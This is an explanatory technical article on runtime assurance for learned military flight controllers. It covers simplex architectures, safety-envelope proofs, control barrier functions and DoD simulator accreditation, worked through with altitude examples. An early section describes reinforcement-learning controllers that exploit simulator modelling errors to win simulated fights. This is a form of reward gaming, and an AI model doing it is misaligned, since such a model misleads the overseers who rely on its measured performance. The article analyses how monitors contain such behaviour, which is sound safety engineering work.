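# Runtime assurance and the credibility of simulators that train military autonomy

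## Training simulators, accreditation and runtime assurance

Runtime assurance means monitoring a machine while it operates and overriding its controller when it is about to break a safety limit. F-16 fighters have carried such a system since 2014 to stop unconscious or distracted pilots from flying into the ground. Engineers now propose using the same method to guard learned controllers, which is control software whose behaviour comes from training, mostly in a simulator, instead of from written rules. No simulator copies the world exactly, so a controller trained in one keeps some of the simulator's errors when it flies. They would accept these errors, put a trusted override around the controller, and hold the simulator to a lower standard. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the simulator was for and who has to accept its results.

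### How a simulator produces a controller

Most learned controllers of this kind come from reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes as improving a decision policy through interaction with an environment, guided by a reward. A policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into a command. Training takes place in a simulator because a real aircraft would not survive the early rounds. The simulator gives the policy, usually a neural network, the state of a simulated aircraft, such as its speed, height and attitude, and the position of an opponent. The policy returns a command for the controls, and the simulator calculates where the aircraft will be a fraction of a second later. A reward function, which engineers write beforehand, then scores the outcome, with a positive number for getting behind the opponent and a strongly negative one for hitting the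 ground. After many such steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the network to make commands that led to high total rewards more likely, and the process repeats.

The quantity that training pushes upward is the expected return. For a policy π in an environment M, it is

$$J_M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here s is the state at step t, a is the command the policy chooses at that step, and R is the reward. The factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight, and the expectation averages over the flights the policy could produce in M. During training, M is the simulator, and nothing in the formula refers to the real aircraft.

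*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and real environments, and the performance gap as the difference between the returns that a particular policy earns in each. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, lists many sources of the reality gap, including errors in mass, inertia, friction and compliance, and the actuators' torque limits, backlash (free play in the mechanism) and delay. Turbulence is also hard to simulate, because it is chaotic and simplified models cannot fully capture it. The simulated objective can also differ from the real one. For example, a simulator may credit a robot with inserting a part because the part reached the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture.

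A controller can learn to exploit such errors or simply adapt to them. Suppose that in the simulator a wing keeps producing lift at steep angles where the real wing would stall. Through trial and error, the controller will eventually find a very tight turn at such an angle, and the learning algorithm will reinforce it because it wins simulated fights. Engineers call this exploiting the error; Aljalbout and colleagues describe policies that do well "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases". Suppose also that the simulated control surfaces move without delay. Even if the controller can't exploit this error, it will learn timing that is wrong for the real aircraft. If the real surfaces lag by a tenth of a second while the aircraft rolls at 200 degrees a second, the aircraft will roll 20 degrees before a correction takes effect.

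Exploitation makes the simulator harder to check. Training drives the simulated aircraft toward whatever conditions earn the most reward, and these may be the conditions in which the simulator is least accurate. A simulator can match flight data closely across ordinary manoeuvres and still give misleading results for a controller that operates mostly outside them.

However, Aljalbout and colleagues hold that a simulator cannot replicate reality exactly and does not need to, since a policy can transfer well if it is robust to the differences. Engineers commonly use domain randomisation, varying the mass, friction and other parameters from one simulated run to the next so that no single wrong value shapes the result. Simulator training was key to quadrotor controllers that beat human champions at drone racing. But the return, the score used to evaluate a controller, is an average. A controller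 that scores almost the same in simulation and in reality may still crash on one flight in ten thousand, and safety officials are concerned with such rare failures.

### What it means to accept a simulation

In the United States, the governing document is Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, which took effect on 17 September 2024. Verification, validation and accreditation have separate definitions.

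- Verification is the process of determining that a model and its data accurately represent "the developer's conceptual description and specifications".
- Validation is the process of determining how accurately they represent the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use".
- Accreditation is the official certification that the simulation is "acceptable for use for a specific purpose".

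The simulator with the missing stall could pass verification if its code correctly computes lift from a formula that omits stall. Validation against flight data would expose the error, but only if someone collected data at steep angles. Accreditation, unlike verification and validation, is a decision by an authorized official, who reviews the evidence and either approves the simulation for a particular use or declines to.

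The "specific intended use" is a detailed document that must state the class of problem (a fielding decision or a trade-off study, for instance), how the team will apply the simulation, and the kinds of output it will use. A simulation is therefore accredited for a particular use, and the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) describes accreditation as "not a broad acceptance of the model". Although the armed services let officials accredit some widely shared models for a whole class of applications, a programme that wants to use such a model in testing still needs accreditation for that specific use. For operational testing, each new use requires a new round of work, which earlier records may shorten.

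The same guidebook reproduces a nine-step procedure from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation. The team first writes the intended-use statement. It then picks the responses it will compare, such as turn rate, and the factors likely to affect them, such as speed and height. Next it sets the acceptability criteria and estimates how much data it needs to judge them. It alternates between model runs and live tests until the model is close enough, verifies the final version, measures the remaining differences from real-world data statistically, and decides whether the model is acceptable for the intended use. A model's credibility depends on that use, since an error of two degrees a second in turn rate might be harmless in a study of fuel consumption but invalidate a study of dogfighting.

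The Department of Defense instruction requires that verification, validation and accreditation be "balanced with the importance, risk, and impacts" of using the results, which leaves the amount of effort open to judgement. An override that lowers the risk of relying on a simulator might therefore seem to justify less effort.

The instruction applies to simulations that support the department's "processes, products, or procedures", which on a plain reading covers a simulator whose product is a controller. The department's examples of simulation output fit training less well. They are engineering measures, statistics and visualisations, which people read before making a decision, whereas a training loop passes its output to a learning algorithm. An official who wanted to accredit a simulator for training would have to work out what "acceptable" means for that purpose, with little help from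 the text.

### Runtime assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with this incident to illustrate the basic design. A monitor tracks the state of the aircraft and the output of the main controller, and a backup controller replaces or modifies the command when safety requires it. In the simplex architecture, the monitor switches control entirely to the backup. The main controller may be a person or a neural network, since the override does not depend on how the command was produced.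 Engineers can therefore concentrate their proofs on the monitor and the backup, and need not repeat them whenever the network changes. They do need to know the safety envelope, which is the set of states from which the backup can still avoid every forbidden state. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is outside its envelope even before it hits the wall, because it can no longer brake in time.

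### Three uses of simulation

A programme that combines a learned controller with an override can use simulation to train the controller, to provide evidence about it, and to provide evidence about the safety envelope. These uses are easy to confuse because the same software may serve all three, but an error has quite different consequences in each.

Errors in a training simulator shape the controller's behaviour. But if the engineers freeze the controller once training ends, others can test it without the simulator. The simulator's quality is fairly weak, indirect evidence about the controller, because a crude simulator may have produced a good controller through randomisation or luck, and an excellent simulator may have produced a bad one because the reward function was wrong.

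When testers use a simulator to evaluate a controller, an error in the simulator doesn't change the controller but misleads people about how well it performs. Much of the Department of Defense's rules address this use. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which sets the rules for models used in operational testing, covers simulations that deliver "results for record in lieu of required live data". Testers use these simulations when no actual enemy system is available, or when scale or safety rules out a live trial. The manual forbids accreditation until verification and validation are complete for the operating conditions that the evaluation will cover. That rule is directly relevant to exploitation, because a learned controller may fly in conditions that nobody thought to check.

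The worst arrangement is to test the controller in the simulator that trained it. The invented fighter would complete its impossible turn in the test too, because the simulator would still omit the stall. DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), already takes a similar precaution with data. It bars training datasets from the evaluation of operational performance and calls for an independent test set that developers do not see. The manual excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature, so the rule applies to the controllers discussed here only by analogy. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closer to this case. It recommends using independent, government-owned simulations, separate from the developer's goals, and comparing their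 results with physical tests. It also names the reality gap as a problem that matters particularly for reinforcement learning.

To find the safety envelope, engineers need a model of how the aircraft moves, including how fast it can roll, how hard it can pull up and how much height it loses in a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues point out that real systems deviate from their models, and that guarantees resting on a model are invalid when the deviation is significant. An error in the model undermines the override itself, however good the learned controller is. If the model overestimates the wing's lift, the monitor will switch too late and the backup will begin a pull-up that the aircraft cannot complete.

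The proposal to relax requirements on the simulator applies to training. Extending it to the model behind the safety envelope would take much more argument. The requirements for that model should, if anything, be stricter, because the override's reliability depends on it. The two uses are also harder to separate in practice than in principle, because every simulation a programme owns may use the same aerodynamic tables. A single wrong entry could then produce the unsafe turn in training, hide it in testing, and place it inside the safety envelope.

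### Who judges what

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Air Force traditionally divides testing. Developmental testers work alongside the designers and check that a system meets its technical specifications and its contract. Their most basic concern is safety of flight. Operational testers give the system to representative crews, in conditions as close as possible to combat, and test whether it can accomplish the mission. A system that fails goes back to developmental testing. At the Department of War's headquarters, the developmental test office belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page (the department has changed its name since it issued the documents above). A separate Director of Operational Test and Evaluation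 (DOT&E) oversees operational testing.

Authority over simulations also depends on whether the test is operational or developmental. For operational tests, each service's operational test agency accredits the simulation, while DOT&E reviews the validation plans and approves the simulation strategy of programmes on its oversight list. For developmental tests, the programme manager and the authority designated by the service's rules work out how to accredit a model. Different bodies may validate the opponent and the friendly aircraft in a simulated dogfight. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on the validity of simulated foreign forces, and the services do so for their own forces in widely shared models.

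Airworthiness officials decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly, in what configuration and within what limits. This is certification, which Hobbs and colleagues define as determining whether a system conforms to criteria or standards for a class of similar systems. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would take some 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. No test programme can demonstrate such a figure by flying, so officials rely on analysis, and a monitor small enough to analyse appeals to them. Senior Pentagon officials also review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

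As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon test policies by the end of the year, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported the auditors' finding that workforce cuts had let weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. In August, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that DOT&E had since removed all its public reports from its website. Outsiders now have less information about how the office judges a system.

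The training simulator does not fit neatly within any of these officials' responsibilities. The developer builds it, developmental testers evaluate the controller trained in it, operational testers accredit simulations for their own tests, and airworthiness officials assess the aircraft. Someone must still decide how much scrutiny the simulator needs, including how good it must be if a monitor can override the controller before the controller does harm.

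## How a simplex architecture overrides a controller

The simplex architecture now guards learned controllers, but Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute originally designed it so that engineers could replace the control software of a factory or a defence system without shutting it down. The usual safeguard was to run the same program on several computers and act on the majority's output. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains that upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect, because the rest outvoted them, while upgrading the majority made the whole system fail if the new version had a bug.

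A simplex architecture gives a new program control of a machine, with a simpler, trusted program ready to take over. The design divides the machine's states into operational states, mishap states (which involve damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. The trusted program's job is to hold the machine in a safe operational state. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod standing on a moving cart, while the designers invited audiences to put bugs into the control program. The designers reported that the changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) still presented the design as a way to change software safely in a running system.

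### Why the backup should be simple

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) turned this into a general argument about reliability. Many engineers believed that software becomes more robust when several teams write different versions of it. Sha asked whether that still holds when the versions have to share one budget. Course slides from the University of Illinois give the model behind his answer:

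$$R=e^{-kCt/E}$$

R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. Suppose one program built with the whole budget has a reliability of 0.9. If three teams split the budget equally, each program's reliability falls to 0.9³, or about 0.73. Even if the three programs fail independently, the probability that a majority of them is right is only about 0.82, so spending the whole budget on one program gives better reliability.

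The formula also suggests reducing C as a remedy. A backup that only has to keep the system safe can be much simpler than a program that also has to perform well, which makes it practical to verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. A fast sorting program is too complex to verify, while bubble sort is slow but easy to prove correct. A small verified component lets the fast program reorder the list but not alter any item, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort does the work instead, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does.

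An aircraft is harder to protect than a list, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct, and no chance to undo a bad one. Sha's method therefore checks whether the backup could still recover from the state the command would lead to, and allows the command if it could. He cites the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate main flight controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the 747, by then in use for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to newer kinds of software in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, putting a simplex layer underneath vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

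### One cycle of control

In each cycle, the learned controller proposes a command, and the backup controller computes its own from the same sensor readings so that one is always ready. The monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the aircraft and checks whether the backup could still recover from there. If it could, the switch sends the proposed command to the control surfaces. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command. The cycle usually repeats many times a second.

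Engineers normally set the monitor to switch with some margin left before recovery becomes impossible. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes how the pendulum system did this with one envelope inside another. The outer envelope contained the rod angles and cart positions from which the pendulum would not fall, and the complex program kept control only inside the inner one. Hobbs and colleagues call the space between the two envelopes a buffer. They advise choosing a backup that steers back toward the inner envelope from anywhere in the buffer, in case a disturbance pushes the system out.

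### The safety proof

The proof needs a precise definition of the safety envelope. Let x be the state of the system, which for an aircraft includes its height, speed and attitude, and let D be the set of forbidden states, such as every state below a minimum height. Time advances in small steps. If the system is in state x and receives command u, its next state is F(x, u). The backup controller is a rule b that gives a command b(x) for each state. A set of states S is a safety envelope for this backup if

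$$S\cap D=\varnothing\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(x,b(x))\in S\ \text{ for every } x\in S.$$

The left-hand condition means that S contains no forbidden state. The right-hand condition means that the backup never takes the system out of S, a property called forward invariance. The largest set that meets both conditions consists of all the states from which this backup would avoid D forever. A different backup would generally have a different envelope, so engineers must choose the backup before they can work out an aircraft's envelope. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest envelope that any controller could achieve within the hardware's limits.

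At step i the learned controller proposes a command ℓᵢ, and the system applies

$$u_i=\begin{cases}\ell_i & \text{if } F(x_i,\ell_i)\in S\\[2pt] b(x_i) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the system starts in S. If it is in S at step i, either the monitor accepts the learned controller's command, which it does only when the next state is in S, or the backup takes over and keeps the system in S. In both cases the system is in S at step i + 1. By induction it is in S at every step, and since S contains no forbidden state, the system never reaches one.

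Nothing in this argument depends on where ℓᵢ came from, so the conclusion holds even for a network trained in a badly flawed simulator.

### What the proof assumes

The argument is short because its assumptions do most of the work:

- The system starts inside S.
- D includes every state that the engineers want to avoid. The proof covers no other kind of harm.
- F correctly predicts the next state for every command, including the effects of wind, delays and any damage.
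- The sensors report the true state to the monitor and the backup.
- The engineers have correctly established both conditions on S, for every state in it.
- The actuators can carry out the backup's commands, and do.
- The monitor, the backup and the switch work as designed and finish each cycle on time.
- The learned controller affects the system only through the command it proposes. It cannot corrupt the monitor's memory, for example, or use up the computing time that the backup needs.
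- The system does not pass through a forbidden state between one step and the next.
- F and D stay the same throughout the flight, or the monitor updates S when they change.

Only one assumption is about the learned controller, namely that it cannot interfere with the other parts, and this depends on how engineers install the software, not how they trained it. The other assumptions are about the aircraft, its surroundings and the trusted parts. Crenshaw acknowledges that the pendulum system could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor, and that a design can withstand only the failures its developers anticipated.

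Engineers can relax the assumption of perfect prediction by adding a disturbance w, such as a gust, so that the next state becomes F(x, u, w). The backup must then keep the state in S for every disturbance in a stated range, and the monitor must accept a command only if the next state would be in S for all of them. The same induction still holds, but the envelope is smaller, and the guarantee still fails if a disturbance falls outside the range.

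The assumption about what happens between steps also needs care, because many monitors check the state at intervals and do not vet each command. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems), Slagel, White and colleagues handle this with a computer-checked proof. They model motion as continuous and let up to τ seconds pass between checks. To use their result, engineers have to show that the system starts safe, that it stays safe between checks while the untrusted controller flies, and that the backup, starting from any state where it might take over, keeps the system safe.

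One of their examples has two drones flying straight at each other. If the drones must stay a distance D apart (here a length, not a set), the backup has to take over while the gap is still larger than

$$D+2V_{\max}\left(\tau+\sqrt{2D/A}\right)$$

The square root is the time the backup needs to move sideways by D at acceleration A. During that time, the drones approach each other at up to twice their maximum speed, V_max. Each extra second between checks therefore adds 2V_max to the switching distance. The formula also assumes that the untrusted controller cannot fly faster than V_max. When a monitor checks only at intervals, engineers need some such limit on how far the controller could move the aircraft before the next check.

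### An altitude example

Consider an aircraft that descends at v = 100 m/s and must not go below 150 m. The backup's recovery is a pull-up with an upward acceleration of a = 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, which begins t = 0.5 seconds after the monitor switches. Assume that the aircraft keeps descending at a constant rate during the delay. It then loses

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}=100\times0.5+\frac{100^2}{2\times20}=50+250=300\ \text{m}$$

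before it levels out. The monitor must switch at 150 + 300 = 450 m. The whole recovery takes five and a half seconds, half a second of delay and five seconds of pull-up.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft descends 10 m between checks. At 460 m, continuing the descent would bring the aircraft to 450 m by the next check. The backup could still recover from there, so the monitor lets the learned controller's command through. At 450 m, continuing would bring the aircraft to 440 m, which is 10 m too low for the backup to recover, so the monitor switches to the backup.

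The switching height rises steeply with the descent rate because the pull-up term grows with the square of the speed. It is 237.5 m at 50 m/s and 1,250 m at 200 m/s. A monitor with one fixed switching height would therefore be too cautious in a shallow descent or too late in a steep one.

Because of the delay, the state the monitor tracks must include commands that have not yet taken effect, as well as height and speed. An aircraft at 400 m, descending at 100 m/s, is safe if the backup took over half a second ago and the pull-up is just beginning. If the learned controller is still flying at that point, it is too late to save the aircraft, because even an immediate switch would let it sink to 100 m. If the learned controller is still steepening the dive when the monitor switches, the descent rate will increase during the delay, and 450 m will be too low to switch safely.

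### Switching to a backup verified in advance

In the altitude example, engineers can write the envelope as a formula and prove its two properties before the flight, so the monitor only has to do a few multiplications during it. This is the classic form of the simplex architecture. It suits small flight computers, and a reviewer can read the whole argument in advance.

Few real envelopes are so simple. An aircraft that can bank and turn above mountains has many more state variables, and the methods for computing invariant sets become impractical as the number grows. Engineers who simplify the problem usually get an envelope much smaller than the true one, so the backup interrupts the learned controller unnecessarily.

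Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that avoids computing the whole safe envelope in advance. Engineers verify only a small set of states that are easy to prove safe, such as circling at a safe height. In flight, the monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's command would lead to and simulates the backup controller from there. It accepts the command if the simulated aircraft avoids every forbidden state and reaches the verified set. A short simulation can therefore allow a much larger envelope than anyone could have written down. The method also adapts more easily to a changing environment, because engineers can update the simulation without recomputing the whole envelope. However, longer simulated recoveries are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

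### Checking the backup's plan in flight

If the monitor simulates the recovery anyway, engineers may not need to verify the backup at all. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines under computer control. The backup can be a neural network that sometimes recommends dangerous actions.

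At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the backup adds commands after it to form a plan. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the system avoids every forbidden state while following the plan and would continue to do so if it then repeated the final command forever. If the monitor accepts the plan, it stores it in place of the old one; otherwise it keeps the old one. The system then carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

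The safety proof is again an induction, now on the stored plan. The system starts with a plan that is permanently safe. At each step, the monitor either keeps that plan or replaces it with another permanently safe one. After the system carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe from the new state. The system therefore always has a safe plan stored, however badly the main controller and the backup perform. The proof requires a safe initial plan, a monitor that never accepts an unsafe plan, and an accurate model for the monitor to simulate, but it no longer requires a verified backup. This approach also requires more computation on the flight computer.

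A monitor could satisfy this proof by rejecting every new plan, which would be safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove when the main controller keeps control. Its command goes through at every step if its commands always leave some way to recover, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real backups and monitors will fall short of these conditions and override some harmless commands.

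In the main case study, simulated F-16s start evenly spaced around a circle, all flying toward the centre at 807 feet per second. An ordinary autopilot steers each one toward a point on the far side, which would make them collide in the middle. The backup consists of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers intended it for pairs of aircraft, so larger groups are a fair test of an unreliable backup. In the initial safe plan, every aircraft circles clockwise indefinitely. The monitor accepts a new plan only if it keeps the aircraft within the limits of the flight model and at least 1,500 feet apart. The plan must also end with their wings nearly level and the distances between them growing.

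| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

In the runs with three and fifteen aircraft, the networks alone let aircraft come closer than the required separation, and Black-Box Simplex prevented this. In the run with four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on detours that left more than three times the required separation, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their intended routes. The fifteen aircraft formed a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

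These runs confirm that the logic works with a poor backup, but they involve no reality gap, because the monitor made its predictions with the same F-16 model that simulated the aircraft. One system also controlled all the aircraft. An enemy pilot would not follow the stored plan, so the monitor would have to allow for every manoeuvre the enemy could make.

Computing time also limits how far ahead the check can simulate. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft on a laptop, and the controllers chose a new course every two seconds. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of each aircraft's flight in that interval, while the aircraft would need nearly two minutes to cross the circle. Faster code or several processors would help. If a check runs out of time, the system does not become unsafe because it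 can still use the stored plan, but the main controller is overridden more often.

### Changing a command as little as possible

The designs described so far either let a command through or discard it. A filter instead replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. If the learned controller turns a little too sharply toward a mountain, the filter can substitute a gentler turn, whereas a switch would impose a full recovery.

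The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safety envelope, zero on its edge and negative outside. Suppose that the system moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. For a learned command ℓ, the filter chooses the available command u that solves

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-\ell\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0.$$

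The product with ∇h(x) is the rate at which h changes under command u. Engineers choose α in advance as an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the envelope, where h is large, more slowly as the system approaches the edge, and not at all on the edge. If the condition holds at every moment, a system that starts inside the envelope stays there. The function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state in the envelope has at least one available command that meets the condition.

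The altitude example shows what this does to a flight. Leave out the reaction delay, and let z be the height, v the descent rate and u the upward acceleration. While the aircraft is descending, a suitable function is h = z − 150 − v²/(2a), which is the height that would be left above the floor after a full pull-up. Its rate of change is −v + vu/a. With α(h) = λh, the condition becomes

$$u\ \ge\ a\left(1-\frac{\lambda h}{v}\right)$$

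With λ = 0.5 per second and a descent rate of 100 m/s, the required acceleration at 600 m is zero, so the filter still allows the aircraft to hold its descent rate. At the same rate, the filter would require 10 m/s² at 500 m and the full 20 m/s² at 400 m. A switch without a delay would do nothing above 400 m and then apply the full 20 m/s² at once.

The filter makes the smallest change at each moment, but it does not necessarily interfere less over the whole flight. In this example, it starts acting 200 m higher than the switch. A larger λ would postpone the intervention and make it more abrupt. To account for the half-second delay, engineers could apply the condition to the state predicted half a second ahead. They also need a margin for the time between updates, since the guarantee assumes that the condition holds continuously.

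Mehmood and colleagues object that such filters are unsafe if the optimisation has no solution or the computer fails to find a good one. The objection does not apply to the altitude example, where a full pull-up always meets the condition. It matters more when the filter must meet several conditions at once. If the ground is close below and another aircraft is just above, one condition may require a climb that the other rules out. Engineers then have to show that, at every point in the envelope, some command meets all the conditions, or give the filter a separate plan for the cases where none does.

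### When the learned controller gets control back

In designs that switch controllers, engineers must decide when to return control to the learned controller. A filter never takes control away entirely, so it doesn't require this decision. The backup keeps the system in S for as long as it is in control, so returning control is safe at any step where the learned controller's command passes the monitor's test. The timing affects how smoothly the aircraft flies and how much of its task it completes.

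Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between unlatched and latched designs. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the monitor's test passes. In the altitude example, the aircraft is too low throughout the pull-up for another half-second of delay to be safe, so the test keeps failing until the aircraft levels out at 150 m. The learned controller would then regain control right at the floor and lose it again as soon as it commanded a descent. This rapid switching, which engineers call chatter, can wear out actuators and disturb other equipment on board.

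A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. For instance, the aircraft might have to climb to 600 m and fly level, or a human operator might have to approve the return. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, holds its recovery until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. If the release condition is too strict, the backup flies for long periods without making progress on the mission.

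Black-Box Simplex returns control whenever the monitor accepts a new plan, even if it rejected the previous one. Mehmood and colleagues tested this with twelve simulated robots crossing a circle. The monitor fell back on a stored plan ten times, and all the robots still reached their targets without a collision.

Slagel and colleagues use separate rules to verify the return of control to the untrusted controller. One rule requires that whenever the release condition holds, the condition for letting the untrusted controller fly also holds. In their example of two drones, the untrusted controller resumes once the drones have passed each other and are more than the required distance apart. Another rule guarantees that at least one possible run of the backup brings the system back to a state in which the untrusted controller may fly, but it does not guarantee that every run will.

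## The argument for asking less of the training simulator

The safety proof for a simplex architecture holds for any learned controller. The argument that the training simulator therefore need not be very good requires four premises about the aircraft and its override, and a rule about how much evidence a simulation needs.

### The premises

1. Engineers can describe every hazard that matters as a set of states, and the monitor can detect in time that the system is heading for one.
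2. The monitor and the backup keep the system out of those states, whatever the learned controller does.
3. The evidence for this protection does not rest on the training simulator.
4. Errors in the simulator can then affect only how well the learned controller does its job, and errors of that kind cost less than accidents.

The conclusion is that the training simulator needs less credibility than it would if the learned controller flew alone.

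Together, the premises about hazards and protection imply that a bad command is harmless. The premise about evidence rules out a circular argument, in which a programme accepts a crude simulator because of the override and accepts the override because it worked in that simulator. The premise about consequences has two parts. The first, that only performance is at stake, follows from the other premises if the override removes every hazard that matters. The second, that poor performance has minor consequences, does not follow from them, because it depends on the mission.

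Any of the premises can fail. Firing on the wrong aircraft can't be described as a breach of a height or speed limit. The figures for a recovery may come from the same aerodynamic tables as the training simulator. A controller that reaches the edge of its envelope on every flight relies on the backup far more than one that seldom does. Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion covers only the simulator's use in training and doesn't specify how much less an official should ask for.

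### Why credibility should depend on risk

The premises imply that an error in the simulator would do less damage. To conclude that people should therefore demand less evidence about the simulator, the argument also needs a rule that a model needs more credibility when it has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision would have worse consequences. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers combines these two factors into a measure of model risk in V&V 40, its standard for computer models of medical devices. NASA weighs the same two factors in NASA-STD-7009, its general standard for models and simulations.

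*Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (Hall and Turner, 2025) describes how the US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division decides how much checking a simulation needs in defence programmes. A simulation needs a lot of evidence behind it if someone might die because of a wrong answer, but it may need less if the error is likely to correct itself as training goes on.

The trainees in their example are people learning to operate a new surface-to-air missile. The main danger is "negative training". An operator who learns in the simulator to overestimate the missile's range will fire at targets beyond it, and one who learns to underestimate it will hold fire on targets within range. A reinforcement learning algorithm can pick up the same false lessons. A human operator may later unlearn them with real equipment, but a controller frozen after training will not. An override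 stops such a controller from crashing the aircraft but does not correct it, so the controller will attempt the same dive on the next flight.

In the Navy's method, assessors derive requirements from a statement of intended use and rate the risk in ten areas, such as the input data, the match between outputs and reality, and the documentation. They list the shortfalls in the evidence and remove any that have a low-risk workaround. The remaining shortfalls require more tests or changes to the model. When the final risk is low, they recommend full accreditation. Otherwise they may recommend accreditation with limitations or modifications, or advise against it.

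A programme could make the argument about simulators within the existing procedure by presenting its override as a workaround. If assessors found no evidence that a simulator reproduces stalls, the programme could reply that the monitor will prevent any stall that endangers the aircraft, and ask them to drop the item. Hall and Turner do not discuss overrides, so the assessors would have to decide for themselves whether the workaround's own risk was low.

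Some shortfalls may need no workaround. In one of Hall and Turner's comparisons, a simulated missile and a real one flew visibly different paths toward the target. Both missed, the simulated missile by half the distance of the real one. This might be good enough for an operator's trainer if the simulator correctly shows which targets are within reach and how long the missile takes to get there.

The rule about influence and consequence applies differently to two decisions a programme has to make. The first is whether the aircraft is safe to fly. A wrong answer can lead to the loss of the aircraft with or without an override, but the override reduces the training simulator's influence because officials now base their answer mainly on evidence about the monitor and the backup. If the same simulator supplies the evidence about the backup, it regains that influence, and the case for asking less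 of it on safety no longer holds. The second decision is whether the controller is good enough to be worth flying. Here the simulator may keep all its influence, and the argument relies on a wrong answer having a smaller consequence, such as a wasted test flight.

### One simulator with and without an override

The earlier altitude example, with its descent at 100 m/s, floor of 150 m and half-second delay, makes the difference concrete. The real aircraft pulls up at 20 m/s², but suppose that the training simulator allows 25 m/s². A simulated recovery then uses up

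$$100\times0.5+\frac{100^2}{2\times25}=250\ \text{m}$$

and the learned controller finds that it can wait until 400 m before pulling up. The real aircraft needs 300 m, so it would level out at 100 m, which is 50 m below the floor.

A monitor whose designers measured the acceleration in flight switches to the backup at 450 m, and the aircraft levels out at 150 m. Because of the simulator's error, the monitor cuts the controller's dive short by 50 m. But if the designers had copied the figure of 25 m/s² from the simulator, the monitor would also have waited until 400 m, and the aircraft would again have sunk to 100 m.

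A programme usually relies on a simulator to answer several questions, and an override affects some of the answers more than others. The table shows this for a hypothetical fighter whose monitor checks only its height above the ground.

| Question the simulator helps to answer | Credibility needed without an override | Credibility needed with an override |
|---|---|---|
| Will the controller stay above the minimum height? | High: an error could cost the aircraft | Low: the evidence comes from the monitor and backup |
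| Will the controller win its practice fights? | Moderate: an error wastes test flights | Moderate: nothing has changed |
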